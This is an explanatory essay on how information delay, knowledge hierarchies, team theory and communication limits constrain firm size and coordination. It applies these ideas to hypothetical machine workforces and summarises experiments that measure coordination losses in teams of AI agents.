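If b = 0.5 and w/σ² = 0.1, a head office over 10 shops works with information 2.3 periods old, and its decisions are worth about 0.20σ² per subordinate. Over 100 shops, the information is 4.6 periods old and the decisions are worth only about 0.04σ². The cost stays at 0.10σ² per subordinate. Value equals cost at about 28 shops, and a head office over a larger firm would cost more than it contributes.

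This is an upper bound, and the best size may be well below it. If every tier also adds one period of fixed delay (α = 1), a head office is not worth having in any firm with more than eight shops. Van Zandt's firms can't trade with each other, so a hierarchy is the only way to coordinate. He expects that allowing for markets would lower the bound further.

Van Zandt proves that there is a limit to the size of the firm if managers are paid any positive wage, but no limit if their wage is zero. Suppose several identical firms merge under a new head office. The existing offices carry on as before, with information as fresh as it was. The new office's information is old, but in this model old information is still slightly better than none, so its decisions add something. If the office is free, the merger is worthwhile, and so is the next one. Delay alone therefore doesn't limit size in this model.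 It makes each successive head office less useful, until the office is no longer worth its managers' wages.

The zero-wage result holds only if the firm can keep adding tiers. If the number of tiers is fixed, offices have to take on more shops as the firm grows, so their information gets older and the firm's size is limited even when managers are free. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) shows the effect of a middle tier in a simpler version of the model. With 1,024 shops and a single central office, all decisions use information 14 periods old. With 32 divisions of 32 shops each, the divisions use information only 9 periods old, but the center's information is 18 periods old and the number of calculations rises by about 4%. Even with free and perfectly loyal managers, there is a reason to delegate, because divisions can act on newer information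 than the center, although they have less of it.

Free managers also don't make it sensible to consult everyone. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, study a firm that tracks one changing quantity by averaging imperfect reports about it. If the firm takes a new sample each period, its average squared error is

σ_ε²/n + dσ_v²,

where σ_ε² is the error variance of a single report, n the number of reports, d the delay, and σ_v² the variance of the change in one period. Suppose that averaging takes log₂ n periods, and that σ_ε² is 100 and σ_v² is 1. The best sample is then 64 reports, and reading 1,024 would make the estimate worse. If the world is ten times as volatile, the best sample is only eight. With free managers, the staff therefore grows as the environment becomes more stable. When managers draw wages, Meagher and colleagues find that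 the staff first grows and then shrinks, because a firm in a very stable environment can keep up by reading very little.

### Faster managers in a faster world

Machine managers cost money because they use chips and electricity, so by Van Zandt's theorem a machine workforce would still have a maximum size. If that maximum is enormous, it would do little to help human competitors, so it is more useful to ask how the maximum changes than whether one exists.

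A faster manager helps twice. Information is fresher when the office uses it, which has the same effect as replacing b with b^μ. Each decision also takes fewer paid hours, so w becomes wμ. The bound is very sensitive to both, as some calculations from the formula show:

| Situation | Effective b | Effective w/σ² | Largest possible firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 28 shops |
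| Managers twice as fast, same hourly wage | 0.71 | 0.05 | about 5,700 |
| The environment also moves twice as fast | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 75 |
| The hourly wage doubles too | 0.5 | 0.1 | 28 |
| Managers and environment 1,000 times as fast, original hourly wage | 0.5 | 0.0001 | about 590,000 |

These figures are not reliable predictions for real companies, because a small change in b changes them greatly. Doubling the managers' speed raises the bound about two-hundredfold. If the environment also becomes twice as fast, the bound rises only from 28 to 75, entirely because decisions are cheaper.

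Much of a firm's environment consists of other firms. If one retailer's machine managers can reset every price in a minute, its rivals' information about those prices goes out of date just as fast. The first company to use machines might be in something like the second row of the table, but it would move toward the third once its rivals had them too. Each firm would then process information much faster than before, yet its head office could be as far behind events as ever. Van Zandt describes the same tension for earlier information technology.

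But the race wouldn't cancel the whole benefit, because much of the environment doesn't consist of rivals with computers. Buildings take time to put up, crops grow at their own pace, and courts and customers decide at human speed. A utility planning its power stations should therefore get more of the benefit than a trading firm. The last row also suggests that cost matters even when rivals speed up equally. Managers who work a thousand times as fast for the same hourly cost make each decision a thousand times cheaper, which in this example allows a firm some 20,000 times as large. But firms might bid against each other for chips and drive up the hourly cost of machine managers. If that cost rose a thousandfold, the bound would be back at 28.

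Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms, contrary to the simple prediction that faster processing makes firms bigger. This may be because the competitive environment also became faster, or because computers made it easier to buy from outside suppliers, which Van Zandt's model excludes. These earlier computers also sped up only part of a manager's work. A spreadsheet does the arithmetic faster, but a person still has to read the result and explain it to a committee. Machine managers would remove that bottleneck, so the old evidence is a weak guide to their effect on firm size.

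### Why a large firm can't just repeat a small one

According to an old argument, large firms should never be at a disadvantage. If a factory with 100 workers is efficient, a company can build ten of them and get ten times the output at ten times the cost. Economists call this constant returns to scale. It works for machinery, and one might expect it to work even better for a machine workforce, because the company could copy its managers as well as its equipment.

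Van Zandt and Radner show where the argument fails. They consider a firm that has to forecast total demand across n markets to decide how much to produce. In a benchmark version, data may cost money but calculation is instantaneous. If the markets are independent and the loss grows with the square of the forecasting error, returns to scale are constant, meaning that a firm with 100 markets does 100 times what a firm with one market does.

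In their main version, data are free but calculation takes time. The large firm can still set up 100 divisions that forecast exactly as the small firms did. But each division produces a forecast only for its own market, and the large firm has to add the forecasts together before it can choose its total output. By then the data are older than those the small firms would have used. The firm could skip that step and let each division set its own output, but then it would no longer be making a joint decision. In this respect it would have turned back into 100 small firms. Under these assumptions, average costs eventually rise with size. (Whether a head office could leave its divisions alone and step in only when that helps is a further problem, which involves motives as well as delay.)

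Size also has two advantages. Independent ups and downs in different markets partly cancel out, so total demand is steadier relative to its size. Information about one market may also help predict others, so the work of processing it is shared among them. If all the markets follow a common trend with some random noise, these advantages outweigh the disadvantages and returns to scale are increasing. A large firm can then estimate the trend from the same few recent figures a small firm would use and apply the estimate to all its markets, without needing fresh data from each one.

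Delay limits a firm more when its decisions depend on fresh local facts. An ice-cream maker whose sales everywhere follow the national weather can grow without falling behind. A repair company that handles unrelated breakdowns gains less from making joint decisions about its crews, and those decisions rely on older information. Replacing the managers with machines would speed up the calculations at both companies, but it wouldn't make breakdowns in one town any more useful for predicting those in another.

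### Passing hard problems upward

In the models so far, every manager has the same skills and the hierarchy exists to combine information. Luis Garicano proposed a different reason in 2000, which is that some people know things that others don't. Learning takes time, so it would be wasteful for every worker to learn to handle rare problems. Workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a specialist, who may pass the hardest to someone more expert. Managers in this model spend their time answering questions.

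The span of control, meaning the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager, then follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a share p of them. Each question takes a fraction h of a period of the manager's time. A fully occupied manager can support

span = 1/(h(1 − p))

workers. If workers solve 80% of their problems and a question takes a tenth of a period, the span is 50. If they learn to solve 95%, it is 200, and the firm needs a quarter as many managers for the same number of workers. Layers become unnecessary when workers can solve nearly everything themselves.

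Machines differ most from people in the cost of knowledge, since one training bill covers every copy of an AI model. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), a firm can use AI systems as independent producers, as workers under a human problem-solver, or as problem-solvers for human workers, but not as both workers and problem-solvers. If every AI system has the same knowledge, a copy that is stuck gains nothing by asking another copy, so a fully automated firm has one layer.

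However, hierarchies needn't flatten steadily on the way to full automation. In the model of *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the best span first narrows and then widens as more of workers' tasks are automated. Under some conditions, the hierarchy eventually collapses into a single layer of workers who know everything they need. A plausible reason for the initial narrowing is that automation lets workers get through more problems. A worker who handles two problems per period instead of one, and still gets stuck on a fifth of them, asks twice as many questions, which cuts the span in the example above from 50 to 25.

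Some layers may also be worth keeping in a machine workforce. Copying knowledge is cheap, but using it may not be, because a larger AI model usually costs more to run. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per problem and solves 90% of them, while a large model costs 20 cents and solves them all. If the small model tries first and passes on its failures, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 cents per problem, compared with 20 cents if everything goes to the large model. This is Garicano's hierarchy again, with computing costs in place of training costs. The saving depends on the small model recognizing its failures, and would be lost if it confidently returned wrong answers.

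Specialization is another reason. In Garicano's original model, people differ only in how much they know, so an expert can solve everything a novice can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and gives each problem two dimensions. A worker needs enough knowledge of both to solve it alone. When neither of two workers knows more than the other in both dimensions, passing problems between them brings gains that don't exist in the one-dimensional model. The paper applies this to people working with machines, but notes that the same mathematics could describe two types of AI model. GM's ignition switch was this kind of problem, because the engineers who understood the switch lacked the relevant knowledge of the airbags. A general AI model trained on both subjects might not have needed to refer the problem, while two specialized models would have needed both a referral and some way to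 recognize that the problem involved both subjects.

Even identical models would have received different information. Every copy at GM could have been trained on how airbags work, but not on a wreck in Wisconsin that hadn't happened yet. Facts like that arise locally and keep changing, so the firm still has to collect and combine them. Cheap machine knowledge is therefore a good reason to expect fewer layers of experts answering questions, but a much weaker reason to expect fewer layers of offices deciding who gets what, because those layers depend on how quickly and cheaply the firm can process new information.

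### What earlier technology did to spans of control

Earlier technology provides a way to test Garicano's model. The model predicts that when workers get tools with better access to information, they can solve a larger share of problems, so they should make more decisions themselves and their managers should be able to supervise more people. With tools that speed up communication, a firm can instead let workers learn less and send more questions upward. If the time per question in the earlier example halves to 0.05 and the share of problems that workers solve falls from 80% to 60%, the span is still 50, but the workers make fewer decisions on their own.

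Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested this in 2014 with data on American and European manufacturers. Software that gave information to plant managers and production workers was associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control. Internal data networks, which mainly make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a more recent model of which positions in a hierarchy AI would fill, cites the study for the point that the two technologies can have different effects. These are associations, and a company that already planned to delegate may have bought the software for that purpose. Even so, it is too simple to say that computers flatten hierarchies. Van Zandt and Radner mention a related 1998 finding by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt that firms with more demand for information technology also decentralized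 more decisions.

Van Zandt's model of delay gives a separate prediction about spans. If managers cost nothing and the number of tiers is fixed, the most profitable span for the head office is 1 − 1/log b, or about 20 at b = 0.95. The span rises to 40 if managers work twice as fast while the environment changes at the same rate, but returns to 20 if the environment also changes twice as fast. A change in observed spans could therefore reflect workers knowing more, questions taking less effort, managers working faster or the market changing faster, and counting people on an organization chart can't show which.

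AI gives workers knowledge, as the factory software did, and makes it easier to send problems elsewhere, as the networks did. The 2014 study can't show which effect would be larger for a machine workforce, because people sent and received every message in its factories, and a faster network didn't help them read faster.

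## Coordination among workers who share an aim

The managers in Radner's and Van Zandt's models never lie, shirk or misunderstand each other, and their only difficulty is that reading takes time. Colleagues who want the same thing can also get in each other's way because neither knows what the other is doing, do the same job twice, or garble a message they meant to pass on accurately. Making staff more loyal would not solve any of these problems.

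### Two offices and one factory

Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began developing in the 1950s, studies this kind of loss on its own. A team in their sense is a group whose members share one payoff but have different information. In the notation of Garicano and Prat, the payoff is

ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ),

where x is the state of the world and aᵢ is the action of member i. Each member sees a signal that depends on x and follows a rule for turning the signal into an action. The best rules are the ones with the highest expected payoff. Bonuses and supervision can't improve on them, because nobody has a private goal to begin with.

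Suppose a company has a north and a south sales office, and its factory can handle one rush order a week. Each week, each office independently has a 50% chance of getting a rush request, and it has to answer the customer before it can talk to the other office. One rush order earns the company 10. If both offices accept one, both orders arrive late and the company earns a total of 4 after refunds.

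| Requests that week | Probability | Payoff if each office accepts its own request | Payoff if the offices can talk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1/2 | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 1/4 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | | 6 | 7.5 |

Accepting is the right decision for each office. If the north has a request, accepting it earns 7 on average (10 if the south has none, 4 if it has one), while declining it earns 5. Letting only one office take rush orders would also average 5. So no other rule would do better with the same information, but the offices still collide in one week out of four.

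A phone call before answering would be worth up to 1.5 a week. But the north only needs to call when it has a request, because the south can treat silence as a no. That halves the number of calls, so a call is worth making if it costs less than 3. Companies that manage by exception do something similar. Their people work independently until one of them sees something abnormal and calls a meeting. Team theory gives the value of such messages but, as Garicano and Prat point out, not their cost.

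Copies of one AI model would face the same problem, and they might have an extra one. If a double order lost the company 6 instead of earning it 4, the best rule without a call would be to let only one office accept. Two copies with identical instructions could easily reach the same answer, so that both accept or both decline. A standing rule that the north goes first would fix this, but somebody would have to set it in advance.

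### Planning for two

The example is easy because it lasts one week. Suppose instead that two workers each see one of two things every day and then take one of two actions, and that a plan has to specify what each does after every possible sequence of observations. Over five days, each worker could face 62 situations, so there are 2⁶² possible plans for one worker and 2¹²⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁷, for the pair. Over four days, the pair would have only 2⁶⁰. Even a computer a billion times faster than today's couldn't check all the plans once the fifth day is added.

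A single decision-maker can avoid checking every plan by starting from the last day, finding the best action in each situation, and working backward. Two workers can't settle the situations one at a time like this, because whether one worker's action is good depends on what the other is doing, and that depends on things the first hasn't seen.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that no method avoids this in the worst case. Planning for one decision-maker who sees everything is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the decision-maker sees only part of the situation, planning is PSPACE-complete, which is probably much harder. For two decision-makers with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete, even if their combined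 observations would reveal everything. No algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, and on a standard assumption the hardest ones take more than exponential time.

The proof uses a puzzle about covering a board with tiles, given rules about which tiles may touch. Each worker receives one square from the environment, without learning the other's, and names a tile for it. The pair loses a point if the squares are neighbors and the tiles aren't allowed to touch, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. To be sure of never losing a point, the workers must agree beforehand on a correct covering of the whole board. A width of a million squares takes only seven digits to write, but a board that size has a trillion squares, so a problem with a short description can need an enormous plan. If the workers could talk after learning their squares, they would only have to find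 two tiles that fit.

Communication helps just as much in general, provided that it is perfect. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) showed that when messages are free, instant and error-free, everyone should report everything. The team's planning problem then becomes that of a single decision-maker who receives all the observations and controls all the actions, and it is no harder to solve. This is close to what Patel imagines for his AI firm. But Pynadath and Tambe acknowledge that real settings rarely meet these conditions, and their model also lets each member absorb everyone's reports without the delay that Radner calculated. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011), when messages have a cost, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is without messages.

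Ordinary work may never resemble the worst case, and companies may not need perfect plans. Approximate methods work well on many problems. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024) describes planners that match or beat earlier ones on most of the standard test problems. It also gives upper limits on what any plan could achieve over as many as 100 steps, which help show how much room is left for improvement. However, Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best plan is NEXP-complete in general. Good approximations therefore depend on the problem having some convenient structure.

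The objection seems mostly right. The theorem doesn't show that coordination is difficult in practice, and human companies function with plans far from optimal. But it does rule out the idea that enough computing power would let any machine workforce coordinate perfectly without communicating. Machine workers would need conventions, rules of thumb and messages too.

### More people, more conversations

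If everyone on a project has to stay in touch with everyone else, n people need n(n − 1)/2 channels, so five people need 10 and fifty need 1,225. This is one reason for Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, set out the law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Adding people also means dividing up the work again and taking experienced staff away from their own tasks to train the newcomers. A new copy of an AI model could read the project's files in minutes, so a machine workforce would avoid most of the training, but the number of channels would grow just as it does with people.

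Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that AI tools make coordination costlier for the people who remain, because each of them produces more output for the others to deal with. In Liang's model, a team of n people with AI tools finishes a task in time

T(n) = cE/n + (β + γτ)n.

Here E is the size of the task and c the human effort that each unit of it needs. Each additional person adds a basic coordination cost β and a cost γτ of fitting that person's output into the whole, where τ is the factor by which AI multiplies output. More people shrink the first term and enlarge the second, so the fastest team has

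n* = √(cE/(β + γτ))

members. In Liang's example, AI that makes people ten times as productive reduces the best team from 100 people to 18. The formula also allows a case that Liang leaves out, in which AI raises output but fitting it together costs nothing extra:

| Case | Best team size | Time to finish | Person-time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| AI, with no extra integration cost | 32 | 32 | 1,000 |
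| AI, with Liang's integration cost | 18 | 55 | 1,000 |

The team shrinks mostly because there is less human work to share. The effort of integration then makes the team smaller still and the project slower than it would otherwise be. The small team still finishes in about half the original time with a tenth of the labor, so the extra coordination effort only reduces a large gain.

Liang chose these parameters rather than measuring them. The paper does cite 2025 records from more than 10,000 developers, who wrote more code with AI while their companies delivered no faster. An integration bottleneck would produce that result, but so would slow testing or approvals, and the tools have improved a great deal since. The argument also depends on people integrating the work at their old speed. If machines both produced and combined the work ten times as fast, the two factors would cancel. Liang's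 model therefore fits a half-automated company better than a machine workforce.

### Losses between layers

Few organizations of fifty people need all 1,225 possible channels. If everyone except the head reports to one superior, 49 channels are enough to connect them, but messages then pass through intermediaries. Oliver Williamson built a theory of firm size on this in 1967. In his model, each layer of a hierarchy carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intended, a shortfall he called control loss. People sometimes distort messages on purpose, but control loss can occur even when everyone is honest, because a manager who condenses a ten-page instruction into one page has to leave something out.

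The losses compound across layers. If each layer preserves 90% of the intended content, six layers preserve 0.90⁶, or 53%. At 99% per layer, they preserve 94%. If each manager has five subordinates, an organization with six layers below the top has 15,625 workers in its bottom layer. On Williamson's assumption, they produce as much useful output as about 8,300 perfectly directed workers at 90% per layer, and 14,700 at 99%. Adding a layer raises total output in both cases, but at 90% it also cuts useful output per worker by a tenth, so cost per unit rises with size.

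Machines could plausibly get from 90% to 99%, since they can attach the original document to every summary and copy it repeatedly without error. Someone still has to read the original, which is less work for machines but still some work. Even 99% is only good enough for short chains. Liang calculates that a process of 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, works 37% of the time.

Multiplying the losses also assumes that each layer drops another tenth of what it receives. Copies of one model might instead choose the same details to keep, so the second copy would keep nearly everything the first had kept, and the loss would hardly compound. But a detail that all the copies would rate as unimportant would be dropped at the first layer, and no later copy would ask about it.

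Talking less also wastes time, because people duplicate work when they don't know what their colleagues are doing. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, quotes a 1940 complaint that an electric utility might have to report its payroll to six federal offices on twelve different forms. In Patacconi's model, no one has private aims, and managers choose how much time to spend coordinating their subordinates. If duplication would turn 1,000 hours of work into 1,200, and 100 hours of planning would cut that to 1,050, the planning saves 50 hours overall. In a simple version of the model, in which every manager has the same number of subordinates, senior managers should spend the most time on coordination because overlaps they fail to prevent spread through more of the hierarchy. As speed becomes more important relative to wages, coordination should be divided more equally,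 with junior managers doing a larger share.

Cheap machine labor would change this calculation. When a deadline is close, a company might do better to let three copies of a machine worker attempt the same job than to make them wait for a plan. Duplicated work would then be common in a well-run machine workforce, although an auditor used to human wages might mistake it for waste.

### Work that can't be divided

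Some work has to happen in sequence however well people communicate. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed this out in 1967 for computers with several processors. If a share p of a job can be divided among N workers and the rest can't, the job speeds up by a factor of

S(N) = 1/((1 − p) + p/N).

With p = 0.95, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 17 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 however many workers are added, because the indivisible 5% of the work takes as long as before. These figures are optimistic because the formula leaves out the time spent on coordination. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that the same limits appear in teams of AI models.

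Amdahl's law limits what a company gains from adding more copies of a worker, but not from making each copy faster. A worker who thinks fifty times as fast finishes the indivisible thinking fifty times as fast too. If the indivisible part is a winter of cold-weather testing, neither more copies nor faster ones will shorten it. The standard reply to Amdahl, from John Gustafson in 1988, is that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. A car maker with a hundred times as many designers might not finish one car much sooner, but it could explore many more designs in the same time.

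### Dividing work so that less talk is needed

The usual remedy for these problems is to divide the work so that most of it needs no coordination between groups. Herbert Simon called systems that can be divided this way "nearly decomposable." His example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room, but heat leaks slowly between rooms. Over a short period one can therefore ignore the other rooms, and over a long one it is enough to know their average temperatures. In a company divided this way, each department could handle its own details and exchange only summaries with the others.

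Goldman and Zilberstein showed that planning becomes much easier when each worker's actions and observations don't affect the other's and together they see everything. It drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the workers also have a single shared goal and every action carries the same penalty, it becomes P-complete. Two robots on Mars that have to meet at their lander can then each plan the quickest route there and ignore the other. If they can push the same rock from opposite sides, their movements are no longer independent and they can't plan this way.

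In a 1980 model that Garicano and Prat describe, Jacques Crémer found that a firm should group its units so that dealings between divisions vary as little as possible. Predictability matters more than volume. An engine plant that ships exactly 1,000 engines a week to another division needs a standing order and hardly any meetings. If the number swings between 0 and 200, the plant and the unit that uses its engines probably belong in the same division, even though they exchange far fewer engines.

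Any such division leads people to stop looking across the boundary. GM could treat the ignition switch and the airbags as separate problems as long as nobody was thinking about the one link between them. Products also tend to be divided along the same boundaries. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structure, which is now called Conway's law. He described eight people who had to write two compilers, programs that translate code for a computer. The five people assigned to the first produced a compiler that ran in five phases, and the three assigned to the second produced one that ran in three.

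Conway's law should apply to machine workers whenever they have separate contexts, because two copies that rarely communicate will also find it easiest to build parts of a system that rarely interact. A machine workforce could redraw team boundaries more often, since a copy that moves to another team doesn't need months to learn the job, but it would still have to notice that the old boundary was in the wrong place.

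A shared vocabulary, or code, makes the remaining messages shorter. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2007) argues that because people can learn only so many terms, a good code has precise words for common events and vague ones for rare events. Suppose a department has two words for four kinds of fault, and fault 1 makes up 70% of its cases while the others make up 10% each. It should use one word for fault 1 and the other for the rest. A listener then has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 possible faults to check on average. If fault 4 is the common one in another department, that department's best code also gives 1.6, but the same words mean different things. A single code for both departments can do no better than 2.0, for instance by grouping the faults in pairs. The company has to choose between good communication within departments and good communication between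 them, or pay for translators.

This loss seems to come largely from human limits. Shared vocabulary is limited by the time people need to learn terms, but copies of one model start with the same very large vocabulary. They could also translate another department's jargon with very little effort. However, workers can share a word without sharing the relevant knowledge, as GM's trouble with stalling cars showed.

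### Copies that share their internal states

Patel expects machine workers to go beyond language and exchange their internal states directly, which is partly why he predicts almost no miscommunication. Such a channel can certainly carry more information than language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts human language at tens of bits per second. An AI model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 150,000 sends at most about 17 bits per token. A small model with 1,536 numbers in its internal state at each layer could send about 25,000 bits for the same token, if each number takes 16 bits.

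*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) already introduced a method for passing along the key-value cache, the stored results of a model's reading that the model consults as it writes. The paper calls the transfer lossless and supports this with a theorem that a receiver with the sender's cache produces the same output as if it had taken in the sender's output directly. This saves the receiver from processing everything again, but the receiver can still misunderstand what it was given, as a person can misunderstand a colleague's complete notes.

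Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested how much receivers learn from a sender's cache. The sender read four made-up facts linking nonsense names to nonsense words, and the receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given word. With the sender's cache, a copy of the model Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it got 23–25%, about the same as guessing, so the sender's cache does convey the facts. But the receivers also got every question right when the facts were in their prompt as plain text, and another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, did better with text (at least 499 out of 500) than with the cache (84–86%). The text condition was meant to check that the questions were answerable, so this isn't a full comparison of the two channels, but the text scores were too high for the cache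 to do much better on simple facts.

Cheng and colleagues then gave receivers the cache from a different question. About 64% of the answers matched the wrong cache, compared with 21–23% for irrelevant facts. The receivers had understood the message but didn't notice that it was about another question. A wider channel does not prevent this kind of miscommunication.

On ordinary test questions, which the receiver could attempt alone, using the cache from the wrong question made very little difference. On one set of medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 percentage points, but swapping in the cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), a smaller study, found that using the right message mattered more. A message raised one model's score on mathematics problems by 15 points, but by about 8 when it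 came from a different problem. Higher scores after an exchange of internal states are therefore poor evidence that the models communicated any information.

How the receiver takes in the message also matters. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave one copy of a small model, the receiver, a passage with the answer blanked out, and gave another copy, the sender, the full text. With some training of a small added component, a receiver that kept its own cache and could also consult the sender's did as well as if it had read the full text itself. Replacing parts of the receiver's cache with very similar ones from other texts reduced its score to zero. Their attempts to share states between models of different families all failed, although they mention another group that had some success with a different method. They also cite a controlled study by Wenzel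 (2026) in which the internal channel matched text but never beat it.

These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the methods are new, so direct exchange may well improve. For now, its clearest benefit is that it saves computing, and its drawback is that outsiders can't read the messages. Patel's footnote about the value of a narrow channel also has some support. In *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, Li, An and Du (2026) passed on only 10–20% of the cache from each AI agent's prompt. They chose the parts by how much attention the sender had paid to each, and added a small correction for what they left out. Accuracy stayed close to that of sending everything, and was higher on several tests.

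As the workforce grows, workers have to choose what to send. If 1,000 copies each sent a colleague everything from 100,000 tokens of reading, the colleague would have 100 million tokens to consider. Sending summaries would bring back Radner's rounds of combining, and the copies would have to decide what to leave out. GM didn't need more communication capacity to get the trooper's report, which was already in its files. Machine investigators would have had the advantage of being able to search every file in the building, but they would still have had to recognize that this report deserved more weight than the conflicting crash records.

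Even workers who understand each other perfectly need to exchange information before they have to act on it. The two sales offices needed only one bit from each other, which they could have sent by telephone. But if both customers demand an answer at the same moment, the offices have to decide before the bit arrives, and they go back to earning 6 a week instead of 7.5. Machine workers could exchange that bit in a few milliseconds, fast enough for any human customer but perhaps not for customers who use machines to place orders.

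## Coordination losses measured in teams of AI agents

Theory explains why dividing a job can cause losses even when the workers are loyal, but not how large those losses are for AI agents. Since 2025, researchers have measured them by giving the same work to one AI agent and to a team of agents. AI models suit these experiments better than people do because copies of one model start with identical abilities, and an experimenter can run the same job fifty times without any copy remembering earlier attempts.

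### Half a maze each

The cleanest of these experiments, *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models on 32 kinds of problem that a capable model can mostly solve alone. The tasks include scheduling meetings across time zones, answering questions about a family tree, packing items into bins and solving a maze on a grid. In the solo version of the maze, one copy of a model sees the whole grid. In the divided version, two copies each see about half of the squares, and they exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation or they reach 50 exchanges.

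The loss, which Sun and colleagues call the collaboration tax, is

tax = s_solo − s_pair,

where each s is an average score between 0 and 1 over 50 runs. Dividing the tax by s_solo gives the share of the solo score that the pair lost. The average share was 28%. Pairs lost 44% on spatial tasks such as mazes, 24% on questions about relationships, and 15% on puzzles with constraints, such as scheduling.

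Some of this could be a reasoning problem, because combining two partial maps is harder than reading one complete map. To check, Sun and colleagues also gave a single copy both halves as separate pieces. These are the average scores:

| Tasks | One copy, whole problem | One copy, both halves | Two copies, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relationships | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
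| Constraints | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single copy kept 93–99% of its score when it had to join the halves itself. The remaining 80–86% of the loss appeared only when two copies had to work together.

Very little of that loss was unavoidable. Pynadath and Tambe showed that team members whose messages are free and error-free should report everything. Some of the mazes had only 49 squares, so either copy could have typed out its half and let the other find the route. Pasting two halves together is risky because Sun and colleagues chose problems that allow several equally good descriptions (one copy may write the row first and the other the column), but a pair can agree on a convention in a message or two. The experiment therefore mostly measures how badly the models converse, rather than a mathematical limit on divided work.

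### How the conversations fail

Sun and colleagues divide a good conversation into four stages. The copies state only facts that one of them can see, ask for the facts they lack, combine both views before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before accepting it. They describe a failure at each stage:

- On a street map, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns in its own half and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls.
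- In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues and drawing conclusions, and neither ever asked what the other knew. They got one of 12 entries right.
- Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then stopped, after four messages in all.
- In another maze, a copy of the same model drew a combined map that marked a square as a wall, described that square as open a few lines later, and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

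In two-thirds of the failed runs, the copies went wrong at two or more stages. In another 13%, they passed all four stages and still failed, so the list of stages is incomplete. People make these mistakes too, but Sun and colleagues tested no human pairs, so their results can't show whether people would have lost more or less.

If bad habits cause the loss, telling the models to avoid them should reduce it. Sun and colleagues added four rules to the instructions: give the source of every fact, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and redo the partner's calculation before agreeing. The rules recovered 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval, 24% to 52%). They also made the copies write 43% more text, and the extra reading partly offsets the improvement.

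The loss falls steadily as models become more capable. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 in a pair, a loss of 6%. On the constraint puzzles, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, perhaps because a partner sometimes catches a mistake. Most of the 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models would probably lose less on the same puzzles.

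When GPT-5 worked with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano, the pair scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model went first. That is about twice the score of two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, but far below that of two copies of GPT-5. A machine workforce that mixed cheap and expensive models to save on computing would lose part of the saving to weaker performance.

### Teams on an equal budget

A second worker doesn't help with the problems Sun and colleagues used, so their results show the losses from working in a team without the benefits. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams on more realistic work. The revised study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team as a whole got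 the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget as a single agent.

The experiments covered four team structures. In an independent team, the AI agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct exchanges between members. The table gives the change relative to a single agent, so +81% in the first row means that success rose from 35% to 63%.

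| Task | Success of one AI agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
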